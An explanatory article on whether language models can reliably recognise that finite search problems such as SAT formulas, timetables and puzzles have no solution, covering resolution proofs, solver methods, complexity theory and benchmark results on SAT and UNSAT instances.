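# Can language models tell when a finite search problem has no solution?

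## What it means for a finite problem to have no solution

A finite search problem consists of a set of constraints and a finite set of candidate solutions. Solving it means finding a candidate that meets every constraint. Sudokus, school timetables, map colourings and logical formulas all have this form. Some of these problems have no solution. A map may need four colours when only three are available, or a school may have too few teachers for any timetable to work. People now give such problems to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which sometimes reply that no solution exists. It is not obvious how much to trust that reply.

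Programs that settle such problems exactly have existed for decades, but they need the problem written in a formal language. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, point out that translating a problem into such a language takes skill and debugging, whereas a language model accepts a description in ordinary words. Their examples of such problems include shift rosters, course timetables, packing and robot movement.

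Suppose a school administrator asks a model for a timetable. If the model returns one, the administrator can check it against the rules. If the model answers that no timetable exists, the administrator has nothing to check, and a wrong answer may lead the school to hire a teacher it did not need or drop a course it could have kept. Mathematicians face the same difficulty. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes the statement that five colours are too few to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. The plane has infinitely many points, but a theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős (given the axiom of choice) reduces this to a finite problem, because if five colours fail for the whole plane, they also fail for some finite set of points.

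### The vocabulary, and one example in full

An instance is one fully specified problem with finitely many candidate solutions, such as timetabling a particular school with its own teachers and rooms. The simplest instances are logical formulas. A variable stands for a statement that is either true or false, such as "class 3B has maths first thing on Monday". A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *a* or *not a*. A clause joins literals with "or", so one true literal is enough to satisfy it. A formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and", so an assignment of true or false to each variable must satisfy every clause. If *a* and *b* stand for two lessons that need the same teacher at the same hour, the clause (*not a* or *not b*) prevents both from taking place.

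A formula is satisfiable, or SAT, if at least one assignment satisfies every clause, and unsatisfiable, or UNSAT, if none does. The Boolean satisfiability problem, or "the SAT problem", is to decide whether a given formula is SAT or UNSAT. The two terms also apply to timetables and puzzles. A witness is a concrete solution that anyone can check against every constraint. A certificate of unsatisfiability is a proof that no witness exists, which a simple program can check. The verdict is the answer itself, SAT or UNSAT.

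Take two variables and four clauses:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b)

With two variables there are only four candidates, and each of them breaks exactly one clause:

| a | b | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | (a or b) |
| false | true | (a or not b) |
| true | false | (not a or b) |
| true | true | (not a or not b) |

So the formula is UNSAT. The table proves this by brute force, but there is also a proof that doesn't require listing the candidates. It uses a single rule called resolution. If one clause contains *x* and another contains *not x*, then the rest of the two clauses, joined by "or", must also hold. (If *x* is false, the rest of the first clause must be true, and if *x* is true, the rest of the second must be.) Applying the rule to (a or b) and (a or not b) removes *b* and leaves (a). Applying it to (not a or b) and (not a or not b) leaves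 (not a). Applying it to (a) and (not a) leaves the empty clause, which has no literals and which no assignment can satisfy. These three steps are a complete proof that no solution exists, and a reader can check each one without knowing how the proof was found.

Without the clause (not a or not b), the assignment *a* = *b* = true satisfies the other three, as a few seconds of checking shows. Removing any other clause also makes the problem solvable, because each clause excludes one assignment that the others allow. A set of constraints that cannot all hold together, but can if any one is removed, is called a minimal unsatisfiable core.

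The two formulas differ by one clause but need very different evidence. A single satisfying assignment proves that a formula is SAT, however it was found, but a proof of UNSAT has to rule out every candidate assignment. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, a study of how models reason about formulas, Sourav and Balwani (2026) say that proposing and checking candidates suits a SAT instance, while an UNSAT instance needs a division into cases and a contradiction in each. Being good at one of these procedures doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

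A proof can cover every candidate without checking each one individually. In a formula with 50 variables, deriving the clause (a) rules out every assignment in which *a* is false, about 563 trillion of them, at once. Proofs of impossibility are practical only because of steps like this, but for some formulas even the shortest resolution proof is far too long to produce.

### How a solver covers every candidate

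A complete search checks every candidate or rules it out by sound reasoning. Most modern complete SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, a refinement of a backtracking method from the early 1960s. Zhang and colleagues describe its core as a loop in which the solver assigns a value to a variable, propagates the consequences, and, when a clause becomes false, analyses the conflict and backtracks. During propagation, if only one literal in a clause can still be true, the solver makes that literal true.

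The loop is short enough to follow by hand on the four-clause formula. The solver starts by setting a to false. Then (a or b) forces b to be true, which makes (a or not b) false. To handle this conflict, the solver resolves the two clauses to get (a), adds it to the formula, and withdraws its decision. The new clause forces a to be true, and (not a or b) then forces b to be true, which makes (not a or not b) false. The solver has no decision left to withdraw, so it returns UNSAT.

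The "learning" in the method's name refers to adding this clause. *Towards an Optimal Separation of Space and Length in Resolution* (2008) explains that at every dead end, the program works out a reason for the failure and stores it as a clause, so that it doesn't fail again for the same reason. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) notes that on an UNSAT formula, the full list of learned clauses amounts to a resolution proof of the contradiction. A solver can therefore write out a certificate as it runs, which a separate program can check.

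Many useful search methods are incomplete. For example, a program can start from a random assignment and keep flipping variables to repair unsatisfied clauses. It finds a witness quickly on many SAT instances, but on an UNSAT instance it keeps flipping variables until it is stopped, and however long it runs, it never proves that no solution exists.

### Where random formulas stop having solutions

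For randomly built formulas, the number of clauses per variable is a decent predictor of whether a formula is SAT or UNSAT. In random 3-SAT, the usual model, each clause contains three different variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. Nearly all formulas are SAT when the ratio of clauses to variables is low and UNSAT when it is high, with an abrupt switch at about 4.26 for large formulas. Zhang and colleagues ran the solver MiniSat on formulas of 75 variables and found that the share of SAT formulas falls steeply around this ratio, while the number of decisions the solver makes peaks near it. The solver needs few decisions well below the switch, where satisfying assignments are plentiful, and well above it, where contradictions turn up early.

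A simple count explains why random formulas stop having solutions as clauses are added. A clause with three literals excludes one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m random clauses has, on average, 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) gives the general form for clauses of any length. Once m exceeds about 5.19n, this average shrinks towards zero as the formulas grow, so almost no formula has a solution. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) lists 5.191 as an early upper bound obtained this way.

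Random formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable with fewer clauses than the average number of solutions suggests, because a tiny minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raises the average. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the average is about 10^40, yet almost every formula has no solution.

Gamarnik's exposition also gives the exact condition under which adding a clause makes a satisfiable formula UNSAT. A variable is frozen if every satisfying assignment gives it the same value. The new clause makes the formula UNSAT exactly when every variable in the clause is frozen at the value that makes its literal false. In the small example with three clauses, the only solution is *a* = *b* = true, so both variables are frozen at true and adding (not *a* or not *b*) makes the formula UNSAT.

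Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that, for each clause length, the switch from solvable to unsolvable random formulas settles at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Ehud Friedgut later proved that the switch becomes arbitrarily abrupt as formulas grow, but left open whether its location keeps shifting. Carenini proved in 2026 that the location settles for every clause length from three up, and OpenAI published a second proof soon afterwards. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) then proved that the ratio for three-literal clauses is at most 4.26678429403, which matches a prediction physicists had made two decades earlier. According to *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026), it is still open whether the prediction is exact for every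 clause length. These results matter little for a single timetable, which isn't random, but they matter a good deal for tests of language models, because a model that merely counted clauses would do well on random formulas far from the switch.

### What a model can answer, and what the answer means

An evaluator who knows the true verdict can sort a model's replies into a small table.

| Reply | Instance is SAT | Instance is UNSAT |
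|---|---|---|
| SAT, with a solution that meets every constraint | valid witness | cannot occur |
| SAT, with a solution that breaks a constraint | invalid witness, though the verdict is right | false SAT claim |
| UNSAT | false UNSAT claim | correct UNSAT verdict |
| No verdict | abstention | abstention |

An invalid witness on a SAT instance needs its own category because it is common. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of combinatorial problems with solver-checked answers, treats each reply as a claim of SAT or UNSAT plus an optional solution. Without tools or a budget for extended reasoning, Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 72.0% of the 329 instances but a fully correct answer on only 18.5%. An invalid witness can also meet nearly all the constraints, but that isn't evidence that another candidate meets them all. In the four-clause formula, every assignment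 satisfies three of the four clauses, and in a random 3-SAT formula, a randomly chosen assignment satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average.

A false SAT claim does limited damage if the user checks the solution that comes with it. An UNSAT verdict comes with no solution to check, so the user can't tell from the verdict alone whether it is correct. Graders face a similar problem. Sourav and Balwani accept a SAT reply only if a solver confirms the assignment, but on UNSAT instances they compare the verdict with the solver's and don't claim that the model's argument is a proof, so a lucky guess counts as correct. They also separate truncated and unreadable replies from wrong ones, which is sensible because a reply that breaks off halfway is neither a verdict nor a deliberate abstention.

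Abstention deserves more respect than it usually gets, because a search can fail to find a solution even when one exists. A claim that no solution exists covers every candidate, and a SAT instance with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments. Trying a thousand of them covers less than a tenth of one percent. If those thousand were chosen at random and all failed, that would be strong evidence that solutions are not common, since so many failures in a row would be very unlikely if one assignment in a hundred worked. It would be almost no evidence against the existence of a single solution. Pati and colleagues found models making this mistake in their reasoning on satisfiable instances, answering UNSAT after failing to find a satisfying assignment. The honest answer in that position is that the search found no solution but did not cover every assignment.

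Sometimes neither verdict is right because the question leaves out information. Suppose a ward manager asks whether three nurses can cover six night shifts, one nurse per night, but doesn't say how many nights each nurse may work. If the limit is two, the roster exists, and if it is one, it does not. The request fits several instances, some SAT and some UNSAT, so a model that answers "impossible" has assumed a limit the manager didn't give. More searching would not help, and the right response is to ask the manager how many nights each nurse may work.

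## What complexity theory does and does not predict

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, gives a formal account of why an UNSAT verdict is harder to support than a SAT one. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if every instance with the answer yes has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a program can check an assignment in one pass through the clauses. A problem is in coNP if every instance with the answer no has such a witness. "Is this formula UNSAT?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

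Nobody knows whether NP equals coNP. If it does, every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate of unsatisfiability of polynomial length. A school administrator told that no timetable exists could then in principle demand such a certificate, though finding it might still be hard. Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that in any proof system, the shortest proofs for some families of unsatisfiable formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's length. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, some program decides SAT in polynomial time, and the record of its run is a polynomial-length certificate for either answer.

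Both questions were open in early December 2026. In a blog post of 3 December, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. The closest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes VP ≠ VNP as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP. It concerns computations that only add and multiply (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Ordinary programs can do more than that, so the proofs don't settle P versus NP.

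### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Theorists have had more success with particular methods of proof. Suppose eleven pigeons must each go into one of ten holes, and no two may share. A program that tried placements one at a time would have to reject all 10^11 of them, but a person can rule them all out in one line, because ten holes with at most one pigeon each hold at most ten pigeons.

The formula for this problem has one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, 110 in all. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have at least one hole, and another 550 prevent any two pigeons from sharing a hole. The formula is UNSAT, so resolution can derive the empty clause from it. But resolution has no step for counting, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes.

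A proof system that works with sums doesn't have this problem. Each pairing of a pigeon with a hole gets a variable that is 1 if the pigeon is in the hole and 0 if not. Each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, so the total for all 11 pigeons is at least 11. Each hole's variables add up to at most 1, so the same total, counted over the 10 holes, is at most 10. Adding these 21 inequalities gives a contradiction. The number of candidates is therefore a very poor guide to how hard an impossibility is to prove, and even the length of the shortest proof depends on which steps the proof system allows.

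Plain conflict-driven solvers work by resolution, so Haken's bound applies to all of them, however well engineered. It does not apply to a language model, which can write the counting argument in words. If 31 lessons all need the school's only laboratory and the week has 30 periods, a model can reject the timetable at once, while a solver working on the bare clauses may search for a very long time. This difference makes it less surprising that tests have found solver effort to be a poor predictor of which formulas models get wrong.

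Long resolution proofs are typical of random UNSAT formulas as well as unusually regular ones like the pigeonhole formulas. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi studied random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables, high enough that a formula is almost certainly UNSAT. They proved that, with probability approaching one as the number of variables n grows, every resolution proof has at least (1 + ε)^n steps, where ε is a positive number that depends on the ratio. Nobody has found a one-line argument for these random formulas like the one for pigeonhole formulas.

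The bound may be weak for small formulas because ε may be tiny. If ε were 0.01, the bound would be about 10^43 steps at 10,000 variables but only about two at 75 variables, the size that Zhang and colleagues used in their solver runs. Both theorems also apply only to resolution, so they don't separate NP from coNP. That would require showing that every proof system has formulas without short proofs.

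### What a model can compute by writing

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and a single pass does a limited amount of computation. A model can do more computation by writing a chain of thought before it answers, because each new token becomes input for the next pass.

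*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), that idealised transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps can decide exactly the problems in P. So if P ≠ NP, no single such transformer can correctly tell, for every formula, whether it is satisfiable using a chain of thought of polynomial length. If P = NP, some transformer can, but training might never find it.

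In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) built such a transformer for 3-SAT. They proved that for any number of variables and clauses, there is a seven-layer transformer that gives the right verdict on every formula up to that size. Its chain of thought carries out a backtracking search, in which a single pass makes deductions from all the clauses at once, so it answers UNSAT only after a complete search. They also turned the construction into a working network, which solved all of their random test formulas.

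The proved limit on the length of the chain is p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. The measured count was usually below 8p × 2^(0.08p), or about 485 tokens for 20 variables, but this expression is also exponential. If it held for larger formulas, a budget of 100,000 tokens would run out at around 90 variables, and 200 variables would take about 105 million tokens. These figures apply to one search method, not to language models in general, since a better procedure could handle more variables on the same budget.

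A model that searches in this way and reaches its token limit before finishing should abstain, but it can still write "UNSAT", which takes only a token or two. The theorems limit only which problems a transformer can get right on every instance, so they don't rule out lucky guesses or answers based on surface features of a formula.

The existence of suitable weights also does not guarantee that training will find them. When Pan and colleagues trained transformers on written-out examples of the same search, the models handled formulas from new distributions when the number of variables was one they had seen in training, but struggled with other numbers. Even the hand-built network has a similar limit, because small numerical errors in attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, stop one fixed set of weights from handling ever larger formulas.

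### A system that is never wrong must sometimes abstain

A more general result appears to bear directly on claims of impossibility. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, but the result depends on how they define these three properties.

An AI system, in their sense, takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains. It is *accurate* if its answers are never wrong. A group of people *trusts* it if they assume, on any grounds, that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has a nonzero chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their Theorem 3.6 applies these definitions to planning. A planning problem has a start state, a goal state and a program that computes where each move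 leads, and the task is to find moves that reach the goal or prove that none do. The theorem states that any deterministic system that is accurate and trusted outputs "don't know" on some planning problem for which a short proof shows that no plan exists.

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. It uses a program that runs the system on the question of whether that same program halts. If the system answers "does not halt", the program stops. Otherwise, the program loops forever.

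| A's answer | What the program then does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| "does not halt" | halts | false claim |
| "halts" | loops forever | false claim |
| "don't know" | loops forever | abstention |

An accurate system can only abstain, so the program loops forever. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can reach this conclusion, but A cannot report it, because the report would make the program halt. The same argument applies to planning if each state is a snapshot of the program as it runs, each move is one step of computation, and the goal is a halted state. No sequence of moves reaches the goal, and A cannot report that.

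The argument is sound, but it doesn't extend to timetables and Sudokus, partly because the planning problems in Theorem 3.6 may have infinitely many states. Panigrahy and Sharan also give a finite version. For any size T, there is a network of T states in which the target is unreachable, and there is a short proof of this. Yet an accurate and trusted system that runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant, will answer "don't know". The obstacle is time, since a system with somewhat more than T steps could explore the whole network. That isn't always practical, because a compact program can describe a network with 10^30 states.

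The instances are also very unusual, because each one contains a call to the system that is trying to solve it. An ordinary problem, such as a school timetable, contains no such call. The authors accept that their result is about worst cases and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that problems involving such calls may become plausible as systems become more general.

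Retraining doesn't remove the difficulty. A successor to A could learn the answer to A's troublesome instance, but the same construction would then produce a new one for the successor. A person would face the same difficulty if the program consulted that person's answer instead of A's, and the authors do not argue that human reasoning is superior. The human proof also assumes that A is accurate. If A is unreliable and answers "does not halt", the program halts and the human "proof" reaches a false conclusion.

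Accuracy here means giving no false answers. Language models don't meet that standard, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that is wrong on, say, one instance in a hundred. The paper relaxes the requirement in one way. If a system always finishes and its probabilities of answering "halts" or "does not halt" are within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 on which the system always abstains. An appendix also gives a solvable planning problem whose solution an accurate system that always finishes cannot report. Self-reference can therefore force a system to abstain whether or not a solution exists.

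### Why none of this gives an error rate

A theorem about how running time grows can change nothing for problems of realistic size. This happened in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which much of the field had worked from since 1999. The hypothesis was that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

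These algorithms count satisfying assignments, so a count of zero means the formula is unsatisfiable. The record of the run certifies that result, and for large random formulas it is shorter than any resolution proof that Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem allows. This is a remarkable gain in theory, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, since the threshold has more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven solvers in practice. The result also does not extend to all of NP. The travelling salesman problem, for example, gains nothing because translating it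 into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Growth rates have no meaning for a single instance, such as one school's timetable. For any given formula, either a program that always prints SAT or one that always prints UNSAT gives the right verdict instantly. Complexity theory becomes informative only when one method has to work for an infinite family of instances.

Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to ordinary cases. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that with current SAT algorithms, people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they go looking for one. Fortnow's December post adds that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow to use.

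A language model can also make errors on problems in an easy class. The four-clause formula in the first section has two literals in each clause, and programs can decide any formula of that kind in time proportional to its length, but a language model can still get one wrong. Complexity theory describes the best possible program for a problem, whereas a model follows whatever procedure its training produced, so tests are needed to find out how often that procedure fails.

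## Tests on logical formulas without tools

Logical formulas make good test material because a program can generate any number of them, at any size, and a solver can label each one SAT or UNSAT with certainty. In the tests described here, models had to answer without running code or calling a solver. Most answered SAT too often, so they mislabeled many UNSAT formulas but rarely labeled a SAT formula UNSAT. A few reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, tended to answer UNSAT too often.

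### Formulas turned into stories

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, used GPT-4o to turn 2,100 formulas into stories. In one of them, Alice, Bob and Carol each decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither, and each clause becomes a condition, for example that Carol avoids rock or Bob plays jazz. The story ends with the question of whether all the conditions can hold at once. A model had to reason step by step and finish with a label, SAT or UNSAT, and the accuracy figures count only the label. To catch faulty stories, the researchers had a language model translate each one back into a formula, and they discarded the puzzle if the solver's verdict on the new formula differed from the original.

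Across 22 models, average accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and it fell much faster on UNSAT puzzles.

| Conditions in the puzzle | Accuracy on SAT | Accuracy on UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 19 (easy) | 82.4% | 70.1% |
| 20 to 30 (medium) | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| 31 to 50 (hard) | 67.3% | 39.3% |

If a program ignored the puzzles and answered at random, the two figures in each row would add up to 100, however often it answered UNSAT. For example, a program that answered UNSAT 40% of the time would get 40% of the UNSAT puzzles and 60% of the SAT puzzles right. On hard puzzles the models' averages add up to 106.6, so the average model did hardly better than guessing. Individual models differed a great deal on these puzzles.

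| Model | Accuracy on hard SAT | Accuracy on hard UNSAT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 124.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 144.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 155.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 156.1 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini detected UNSAT puzzles much better than chance. It identified 65.0% of them, which Wei and colleagues describe as close to the random baseline of 50%. But it also got 91.1% of the hard SAT puzzles right, so it made false UNSAT claims on at most 8.9% of them. Random guessing that answered UNSAT 8.9% of the time would detect only 8.9% of the UNSAT puzzles.

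The same figures can be used to estimate how often an UNSAT verdict is correct. If SAT and UNSAT puzzles are equally common, and every mistake on a SAT puzzle is a false UNSAT claim, then an UNSAT verdict is right 88% of the time for o4-mini (65.0 out of 73.9), 75% for DeepSeek-R1, and 50% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 detects more of the unsolvable puzzles than o4-mini, but its UNSAT verdicts are less reliable because it also labels more solvable puzzles UNSAT.

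The puzzles are smaller than their variable count suggests, because they average 35.8 variables but only 20.6 clauses. A minimal unsatisfiable core always has more clauses than variables, so an UNSAT puzzle with 20 clauses contains a contradiction that involves at most 19 variables.

### How the number of clauses gives the answer away

On random 3-SAT formulas far from the switch, a model can do well just by judging the ratio of clauses to variables. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) examines how accuracy changes with this ratio, using formulas with at most 10 variables. Some are presented as menus, where each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner, who is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. The model must write an order that suits everyone, or empty lists if no such order exists.

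GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did well when formulas had few clauses or very many. In between, where random formulas may or may not have a solution, their accuracy fell to about 10%. DeepSeek-R1 did better in this hard range than the other four did in the easy ones.

An accuracy of 10% is lower than a model could get by returning an empty list for every formula, which would be right on all the UNSAT ones, about half of the formulas near the switch. If half of the formulas in the hard range were UNSAT, these models detected at most a fifth of the UNSAT ones. The authors suspect that the good results on formulas with very many clauses come from a shortcut, because models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiability, and the UNSAT formulas in this data tend to be longer.

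Formulas with a larger share of satisfying assignments were also easier for every model except DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy stayed level. *SATURN* (2025), which presents a method for training models on SAT problems, similarly uses the expected number of solutions to estimate how hard a formula is for a model. It argues for this measure on the grounds that a peak in difficulty at the switch is hard to observe in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's steady accuracy is impressive, but ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. Even at that size, it sometimes said that a solvable formula had no solution, in one case after leaving part of its search unexplored.

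Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on 12 models, using 320 random formulas of 75 variables each at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. They asked the models for step-by-step work, a verdict and, for SAT, a value for every variable. They also asked how many decisions and dead ends the model had gone through, but the reported counts were unrelated to the solver's.

Most models answered SAT almost regardless of the formula, so they were close to 100% accurate at a ratio of 3.5, where nearly every formula is SAT, and close to zero at 5.0 and above, where nearly every formula is UNSAT. GPT-5 was the only model whose share of SAT verdicts fell steadily as clauses were added, though it fell later and more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas. OpenAI's o1 was biased toward UNSAT, which helped it at high ratios but made it less accurate than most models at 3.5.

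To remove the clue, the next test used UNSAT formulas at ratios from 3.5 to 4.0, where random formulas are mostly SAT. Formulas were generated and the SAT ones discarded, leaving 70 UNSAT formulas at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. Detection rates fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. Reasoning models such as GPT-5, o1 and o3-mini declined less than the others, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed almost every large formula. However, every formula in this test was UNSAT, so a model that always answered UNSAT would score 100%.

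### Formulas one edit apart

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by pairing each UNSAT formula with an almost identical SAT one. They picked a clause at random and tried flipping one literal, then replacing one literal with another variable, then deleting the clause, and stopped as soon as the solver found the formula satisfiable. In the four-clause formula from the first section, flipping *a* in the last clause is enough. It turns (not *a* or not *b*) into (*a* or not *b*), and *a* = *b* = true then satisfies every clause. The paired formulas have nearly the same length and ratio, so neither property reveals which one is satisfiable.

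The SAT partners are probably harder to solve than most SAT formulas of the same size, which would make them a good test of whether a model gives up too early. Adding the original clause back to a partner would make it UNSAT, so by the condition in the first section, the three variables in that clause are frozen, meaning they have the same values in every solution. A search that sets any of them wrongly will fail.

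The authors score a model by its Accurate Differentiation Rate, or ADR, which is the share of pairs on which it gets both verdicts right. Let *s* be the share of SAT formulas it gets right and *u* the share of UNSAT formulas, so that its accuracy is (*s* + *u*)/2. A pair counts only if its SAT member is right, so the ADR is at most *s*, and by the same reasoning it is at most *u*. For the lower bound, the model gets the SAT member wrong in a share 1 − *s* of the pairs and the UNSAT member wrong in a share 1 − *u*. At most (1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*) of the pairs can then contain a mistake, which leaves at least *s* + *u* − 1 without one. Together:

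*s* + *u* − 1 ≤ ADR ≤ min(*s*, *u*) ≤ accuracy

A few simple cases show how the ADR differs from accuracy.

| How the model answers | *s* | *u* | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always SAT | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| same verdict for both members, SAT for half of the pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| tosses a coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| right on all SAT and 60% of UNSAT formulas | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

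If an edit leaves the number of clauses unchanged, a model that judges by that number gives the same answer for both formulas in the pair. Like the model in the second row, it gets exactly one of them right and scores zero.

On the smallest formulas, the ADR was close to 1. From 25 variables up, models without long reasoning typically scored below 0.2, which is worse than tossing a coin, but their accuracy stayed around 0.5, so they usually gave both members of a pair the same verdict. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 0.79 at 25 variables. By the inequalities above, it got at least 79% of each kind right, so its false-UNSAT rate was at most 21%, and its accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.895. With 70 pairs, the statistical margin on its ADR runs from about 0.68 to 0.87.

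At 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 0.35, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. The 0.35 must leave out the unfinished pairs, because counting them as failures would cap the score at 0.2. If this run used the usual 70 pairs, at most 14 finished, and five right out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.16 to 0.61. The finished pairs are also not a random sample, since easier formulas probably finish sooner. Counting every unfinished pair as a failure would lower the score to 0.07 or less.

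GPT-5 usually failed to answer in time at 50 variables, so the test gives very little evidence about how often its answers were wrong. A timeout gives the user no answer, which does less harm than a wrong one. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and none of the formula tests described here covers a model released since mid-2026, so 25 variables is a poor guide to the limit for current models.

The ADR also doesn't show which member of a pair a model got wrong. On pairs of graph-colouring problems of size 30, GPT-5 scored an ADR of 0.60 with an accuracy of 0.77. Its published precision and recall imply that it judged roughly three-quarters of the solvable problems and three-quarters of the unsolvable ones correctly, so it made the two kinds of error about equally often. A model that found every solution but missed 40% of the UNSAT instances would have the same ADR, but its UNSAT verdicts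 would never be wrong.

Rewriting the same formulas as other problems made them harder. Zhang and colleagues translated their pairs into vertex cover problems, which ask whether at most *k* points of a network can be chosen so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. Across all models, the verdict on a formula matched the verdict on its vertex cover version 75.3% of the time and the verdict on a box-packing version 80.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that models apply stable decision rules across representations. It is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model that always answers SAT would give matching verdicts every time.

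### Chains of implications

Formulas with two literals per clause, known as 2-SAT, are an easier test because a fast method can always determine whether they have a solution. The clause (not *a* or *b*) means that if *a* is true, then *b* is true, so each clause gives implications that a reader can chain together. A 2-SAT formula is UNSAT exactly when some variable implies its own negation and the negation implies the variable. In the four-clause formula, *a* implies *b*, which implies not *a*, and not *a* implies *b*, which implies *a*, so either value of *a* leads to a contradiction.

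Zhang and colleagues gave three models 70 pairs of 2-SAT formulas at each of several sizes up to 50 variables. GPT-5 had a high ADR at every size. Claude Opus 4 failed almost every pair with more than 10 variables, mostly because it kept answering that formulas were satisfiable.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built UNSAT formulas of 5 to 100 clauses directly from such chains and described them in plain sentences about party guests, team members or locked doors. They used ten formulas at each of seven sizes and worded each formula six ways, which gave 420 prompts for each of the seven openly available models they tested. Their accuracy figures and count of SAT answers together show the outcome of every prompt.

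| Model | Correct UNSAT verdict | False SAT claim | No readable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 89.0% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.6% | 26.4% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 39.3% | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.1% | 20.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 11.4% | 88.3% | 0.2% |

Llama-3.3 70B, the only one of the seven models not designed to write out long reasoning, wrongly labeled 88.3% of the UNSAT formulas as SAT and got none of the five-clause prompts right. The others did well on short chains and worse on long ones. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, recognized over 90% of the formulas with up to 20 clauses as UNSAT but only 40% of those with 100, and all of its mistakes were false claims of SAT.

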